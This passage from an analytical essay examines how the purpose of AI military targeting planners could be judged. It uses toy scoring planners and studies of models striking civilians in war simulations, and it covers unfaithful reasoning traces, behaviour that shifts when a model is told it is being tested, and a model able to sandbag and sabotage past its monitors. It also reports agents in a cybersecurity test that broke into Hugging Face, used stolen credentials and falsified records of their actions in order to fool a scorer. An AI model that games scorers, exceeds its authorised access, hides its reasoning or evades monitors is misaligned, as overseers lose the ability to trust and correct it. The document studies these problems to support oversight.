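Planner 2 passes the test, though, because it scores points for deaths as an end in themselves, and the rockets would be destroyed whether or not anyone lived above them. Only the condition against intending bad effects can exclude it, and the program cannot work out what a planner intends, so somebody has to supply that information. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so the doctrine permits only the other car's action.

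They argue that intentions cannot always be derived from a score, since most people would give winning a million dollars a high score without intending to win it. This is a good objection to inferring intentions from a score alone. Ward and colleagues' definition also uses the agent's causal model and its choice, so it doesn't imply that people intend to win money they have no way of getting. Their definition could supply the missing information about Planner 2.

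The removal test can also fail when a harm and a benefit involve the same object, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge. Suppose the program describes the harm at the rocket store as "the block collapses on the residents". Removing everything involved in that harm removes the block, and with it the fact that the rockets are in its basement. The program can then no longer show that the bomb destroys the rockets, so it classifies the deaths as a means even for the first officer.

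### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The definitions based on scores have the same difficulty. If Planner 1's model has a single variable for "block destroyed with the residents in it", the guarantee that makes the small bomb as good as the large one includes the deaths, so Planner 1 counts as intending them. If the model has separate variables for the rockets and the deaths, Planner 1 does not count as intending the deaths. If the model has no variable for the residents, their deaths cannot lie on a path from the decision to the score, so no planner using that model can count as intending them.

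The same closeness problem arises in a version of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, in which the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, whereas a single variable for both means that person intends the death. They suggest that a single variable is appropriate if that person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

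By that standard, the model of the rocket store needs separate variables for the rockets' destruction and the residents' deaths, because anyone can imagine the rockets being destroyed while the residents are out. The standard is less helpful for an officer who says he wanted to frighten other neighbourhoods with rubble, not deaths. He can imagine the block collapsing without killing anyone, but the definition doesn't determine whether the model should make the fear depend on the collapse or on the deaths. The deaths are a side effect if the fear depends on the collapse, and a means if it depends on the deaths.

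A system's aim can be hidden when one effect of its attack causes another. Suppose a planner's only bomb is certain to bring down a block, which scores 100 points, and the collapse will kill eight residents, which scores 2 points each. Attacking scores 116. If the block were guaranteed to collapse whether or not the planner attacked, the residents would die anyway, so not attacking would also score 116. The collapse alone is therefore enough to explain the attack, and the deaths appear unintended even though the planner gains 16 points from them.

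Sander Beckers, who also works on formal definitions of responsibility, pointed this flaw out to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In his example, a student studies for good grades that will also get her a job. She values both, but guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job, so on their definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Their remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The rocket store example could be changed in a similar way, by separating the destruction of the rockets from the collapse of the block and attaching the 100 points to the rockets. Guaranteeing only the rockets' destruction would then give 100 points, short of 116, so the deaths would also be needed to explain the attack.

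The person who builds the model can therefore strongly influence the result. Leaving the residents out of the model is the easiest way to make a system incapable of intending to kill them, but it also makes the system more dangerous.

### An intention rule without a proportionality rule

Planner 1 passes the intention test and still chooses the large bomb, with eight expected deaths, over the small bomb, with one. The large bomb scores 15 points more before deaths are counted, and each expected death subtracts only 1 point, so the seven additional deaths don't change the choice. If each death subtracted 3 points, the large bomb would score 71 and the small bomb 77, and the planner would choose the small one. The choice changes when the penalty exceeds about 2.1 points per death.

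Dividing 100 by the penalty gives V, the number of deaths that destroying the store with certainty would justify.

| Penalty per death | V | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87 | 79 | A |
| 1.67 | 60 | 81.7 | 78.3 | A |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 77 | B |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 70 | B |

Every planner in the table loses points when residents die, so none has an incentive to kill them. An intention rule gives no reason to prefer a penalty of 10 to a penalty of 1. Experts who would accept 10 deaths and experts who would accept 60 could each build a planner that satisfies the rule, and the two planners would drop different bombs. With no penalty, the large bomb would score higher, 95 to 80, even if it killed 800 people, and the planner would still not intend their deaths. Walzer made the same objection to double effect.

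Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program requires an action's good effects to outweigh its bad ones, but it judges each action separately. Both bombs do far more good than harm by Planner 1's scores, so both meet this requirement. The program doesn't require the planner to choose the less harmful bomb, though the duty of precaution might.

A rule that rejects every plan with deaths among its intended outcomes can favour the wrong planner. The planner with a penalty of 3 chooses the small bomb because one person will die instead of eight. Suppose its model has a single variable for the number of deaths. Fixing that variable at one would raise the large bomb's score from 71 to 92, above the small bomb's 77, and the planner would then choose the large bomb. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intentionally causes the number of deaths to be one. The rule would reject this planner's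 small bomb and let Planner 1 drop the large one. Giving each resident a separate variable solves the problem. The planner then intends the survival of the seven people it spares, but not the death of the one who would die under either bomb.

A proportionality rule without an intention rule would let Planner 2 seek deaths within the limit. Suppose the residents will all go out for an hour and the large bomb will work just as well then. Planner 1 waits, because attacking an empty block raises its score from 87 to 95. Planner 2 attacks while they are at home, because waiting would lower its score from 111 to 95. A limit of ten expected deaths would permit that attack, and Planner 2 would score even higher with a strike that killed ten.

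## What can serve as evidence of an AI system's purpose

Planner 1 and Planner 2 were easy to tell apart because their scores for each death were written down. A language model has no such scores. Its developers train it on text and then reward the answers they approve of, and its habits may not match what they meant to reward. Suppose a planner built on a language model chooses the large bomb for the rocket store and writes that it wanted the higher chance of success, but an officer who wanted the residents dead could write the same sentence. An investigator would have to rely on the kinds of evidence used against people: the attacker's own explanation, records from before the attack, his conduct over time, and what he did to spare civilians.

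### Explanations, refusals and announcements

Judges distrust an accused officer's explanation because he has reason to lie, but they know roughly what he might be hiding. They can ask whether a familiar motive, such as revenge, ambition or fear, fits his conduct. A language model's explanation, however, can be wrong even if the model isn't hiding anything. If developers reward explanations that people find acceptable, the model will learn to give acceptable explanations, whatever led to its decision.

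A model's ability to recite the law also doesn't show how it will choose targets. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of armed conflict, such as by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and some cited the relevant rules. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused more than 98%.

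GPT-4o did much worse in a simulated war than when it was given an openly unlawful request. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 with each of three models. In each war, a single model controlled six invented states and chose their moves over 14 turns from a menu of 30 actions. The menu included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets and five civilian ones: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

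| Model | Wars with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per war |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

These models are now old, and a menu that lists a refugee camp as a target may suggest that striking it is acceptable. But a planner that picks the hospital when the same menu offers a command bunker has chosen a civilian object, which is enough to breach the rule of distinction. The choice doesn't show what the planner hoped to gain. The private reasons the models wrote before each move might have helped show this, but Drinkall analysed only the moves and left the reasons for later research.

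In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared what models announced with what they did. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn they wrote a private assessment, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Its record in the early turns was therefore poor evidence of whether it would do what it announced in the most dangerous ones.

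In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". If this description was sincere, the campaign was aimed at military objectives. But the passage Payne quotes contains no estimate of how many civilians the weapons would kill, so even a sincere description wouldn't show whether the campaign was proportionate.

### What reasoning traces leave out

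Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. Like a military chat log, it is written before anyone knows the outcome, but it is useful as evidence of purpose only if it includes the considerations that actually determined the choice.

Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace acknowledges this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the traces acknowledged the influence in as few as 25% of cases.

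*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates, but they depend heavily on the scoring method. A language model acting as judge counted 69.7% of the traces as faithful. A second method, which combined keyword searches with another model, counted 82.6%. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A keyword search can show that a trace mentions the user's opinion, but not that the trace gives it as the reason for the answer.

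Models also acknowledged hints in their traces but left them out of their answers, so a commander who reads only a planner's recommendation could miss an influence that the trace would have shown him. In every family of models, the models were less likely to acknowledge hints in their traces when the hints applied social pressure than when they involved breaking a rule. If the commander has remarked that he would be glad to see the whole block gone, the planner might choose the large bomb because of that remark but mention only the chance of destroying the rockets in its trace.

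Traces are therefore more useful for showing that a system had an unlawful aim than for showing that its aim was lawful. If the planner's trace contains a proposal to kill the residents to frighten other neighbourhoods, an investigator has strong evidence of an unlawful aim, though he should still check that this reasoning affected the choice. A trace that mentions only the rockets is much weaker evidence of a lawful aim.

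Incriminating traces may also become rarer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

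OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, the technical report released with the model, also describes a decrease on OpenAI's standard evaluations, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on reasoning traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces contain less incriminating text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

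Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped architecture, which lets a model do more of its processing without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Investigators would then have no readable record of its reasoning from before the act.

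### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use probes, simple programs trained to detect particular information in those numbers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

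A similar probe might show that the planner had chosen the large bomb before it wrote anything about the residents. That would be a good reason to distrust its trace, much as a judge would distrust a legal memo written after the strike it was supposed to authorise. But the probe would not show why the planner chose that bomb.

A probe showing that the planner expected residents to die would be evidence of knowledge, which both officers who bombed the rocket store had. To find evidence of purpose, researchers would have to alter that expectation inside the model and see whether the planner still chose the large bomb. They would also need to show that they had changed nothing else, which is difficult if the same activations help represent the building, the rockets and the people. The planner may not have a single goal, since a preference for large bombs could result from many small habits learned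 in training.

### Rerunning the decision

If investigators have kept an AI planner's model, its instructions and the information it received, they can rerun its decision about an attack almost exactly as it happened but with one fact changed, which no court can do with a general.

A test of an AI system's purpose has to change a fact that would lead systems with different purposes to choose differently. Emptying the flats would not distinguish Planner 1 from Planner 2, because both would still choose the large bomb. Investigators could instead make the small bomb as reliable as the large one. Only Planner 1 would then switch to the small bomb, and investigators could see this without knowing either planner's scores.

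Language models add a complication because they often give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models thousands of prompts about nuclear policy and ran each prompt five times. On prompts about escalating a conflict, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the researchers shuffled the order of the options for every run.

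A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a planner chooses the large bomb in three of five runs with the original facts and in two of five when the small bomb is equally reliable. The difference could easily be due to chance. With 60 and 40 out of 100, a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the changed fact had no effect.

If changing a fact clearly changes a system's choice, that shows only that the fact mattered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and that their experiment can't settle whether they are. But some differences would be hard to explain innocently, such as the planner switching from the small bomb to the large one when investigators changed only the residents' ethnicity. Prosecutors can never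 get this kind of evidence against a general, because they can't rerun his decision with one fact changed.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A rerun is useful only if the system behaves the same way in it as in operation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The prompt listed five factors, each set to low or high, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

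The additional sentence lowered the average rating for willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Lowering all the ratings together might not matter much to an investigator comparing reruns with each other, but the sentence also changed how much each fact affected the ratings. The table shows how far the ratings moved, in either direction, when a fact changed from low to high, measured in standard deviations of each model's ratings.

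| Fact | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. The small increase in the effect of civilian victims could be chance.

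If a rerun looks like a test, an investigator might therefore conclude that a planner puts civilians ahead of military success when it does the reverse in operation. This could happen even if the planner is not deceiving anyone. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was faking, and the models may have taken the sentence as a clue about which values to apply. That clue was unusually direct, and subtler signs of a test might have smaller effects. The models were also asked whether to start a war, not which target to strike, so the result may not apply to targeting.

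Chupilkin recommends that auditors vary how obvious the test is and compare the results. After a real strike, investigators could go further and rerun the planner on its original inputs with one line changed. If the change were realistic, little in the inputs would lead the planner to treat the rerun differently from the original decision.

### A real attempt to establish motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes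 what they found.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

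The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. They had Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol could give an agent several tags, and it tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. When Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the investigators warn that the two were often hard to separate.

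The agents' behavior supports this conclusion. Many were already confident their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so stolen answers would not have helped them much. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The evidence about what the agents knew is stronger than the evidence about what they wanted. In many transcripts the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised access only to the test's own target. Another argued for continuing, saying that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Similar messages from a human officer would help a prosecutor prove what the officer knew.

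Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and did not have time to check the motive tags in detail. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, although the cases they found were small trials. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, commented that investigators should have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

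The most important limitation was that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable. The agents were also trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. The investigators could not test what would have happened if the agents had known that OpenAI did not use that kind of scorer.

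The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed broader inquiries, which would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced a model's misbehaviour. A developer can keep a complete record of a model's training, whereas nobody has a complete record of what shaped a general's character. If the record showed that training had rewarded a planner for strikes that killed more people, it would be strong evidence of the planner's purpose. A record without such rewards would be less conclusive, because a model can learn something its developers never meant to teach.

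### Precautions taken and skipped

Precautions are good evidence of a human attacker's aim because taking them means accepting risk or giving up an advantage, as the soldiers clearing cellars did when they shouted a warning. If an AI planner checks for civilians because its software forces it to, the check shows only that its engineers took care. The planner's choices are better evidence of its aim when it is free to skip a check, and when checking takes time or lowers its chance of success.

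Skipped precautions are also different evidence when the planner is an AI system, because the laziness, exhaustion and fear that explain many human failures don't apply to software. If an AI planner had a recent image of the school in Minab and several minutes to spare, but still relied on an old database entry, investigators would have fewer innocent explanations. The most likely one would be that its developers had never trained it to check, which would be negligence on their part rather than a wish to hit children.

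Some agents in the Hugging Face attack held back. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. This restraint suggests these agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did, and that no agent alerted a human.

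### Whether to keep a test of aim

Because evidence of a system's aim is so unreliable, armies and regulators could stop looking for it and instead judge a planner by the civilian harm it causes and by whether it verifies its targets, chooses the less harmful weapon and calls off attacks when the facts change. Investigators can check all of this without trusting a trace. The people who decide whether to use a planner might need to know no more about its aims than Thomson's pilot needed to know about his own. A test of aim could even do harm by giving developers a reason to train planners to write innocent-looking traces.

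Aim also matters less when there is nobody to condemn. One reason to distinguish the two officers at the rocket store is that one deserves a much worse punishment. A planner cannot serve a prison sentence, and the harm to the people killed is the same whether Planner 1 or Planner 2 caused it.

Outcomes can also be misleading evidence of purpose. In the game in which GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign against military targets, a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. The campaign was alarming in itself, but scoring the model on results would also hold it responsible for the accident. Judging the model by expected harm, as the proportionality rule does, would avoid this, but someone would have to establish what the planner could have foreseen.

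A more serious problem is that a planner with a good record may be dangerous in new circumstances. Planner 1 and Planner 2 could bomb 100 rocket stores with the same weapon and the same forecast of eight deaths each time. Their records would be identical as long as the large bomb was more reliable. Once the army bought a better small bomb, Planner 1 would switch to it, while Planner 2 would keep using the large one, with seven more expected deaths per strike. A regulator who looked only at outcomes and precautions would discover this difference after people had died, but could have found it in advance by rerunning an early decision with a better small bomb.

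This is the best reason to keep a test of aim, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a planner has a mind. The test would check what the planner does when killing civilians no longer helps it destroy the target. If it still prefers the deadlier option, the army has good reason not to use it. A planner that passes should still have to meet every requirement on harm and precautions, because it may have recognised that it was being tested or, like Planner 1, may still accept too many deaths.
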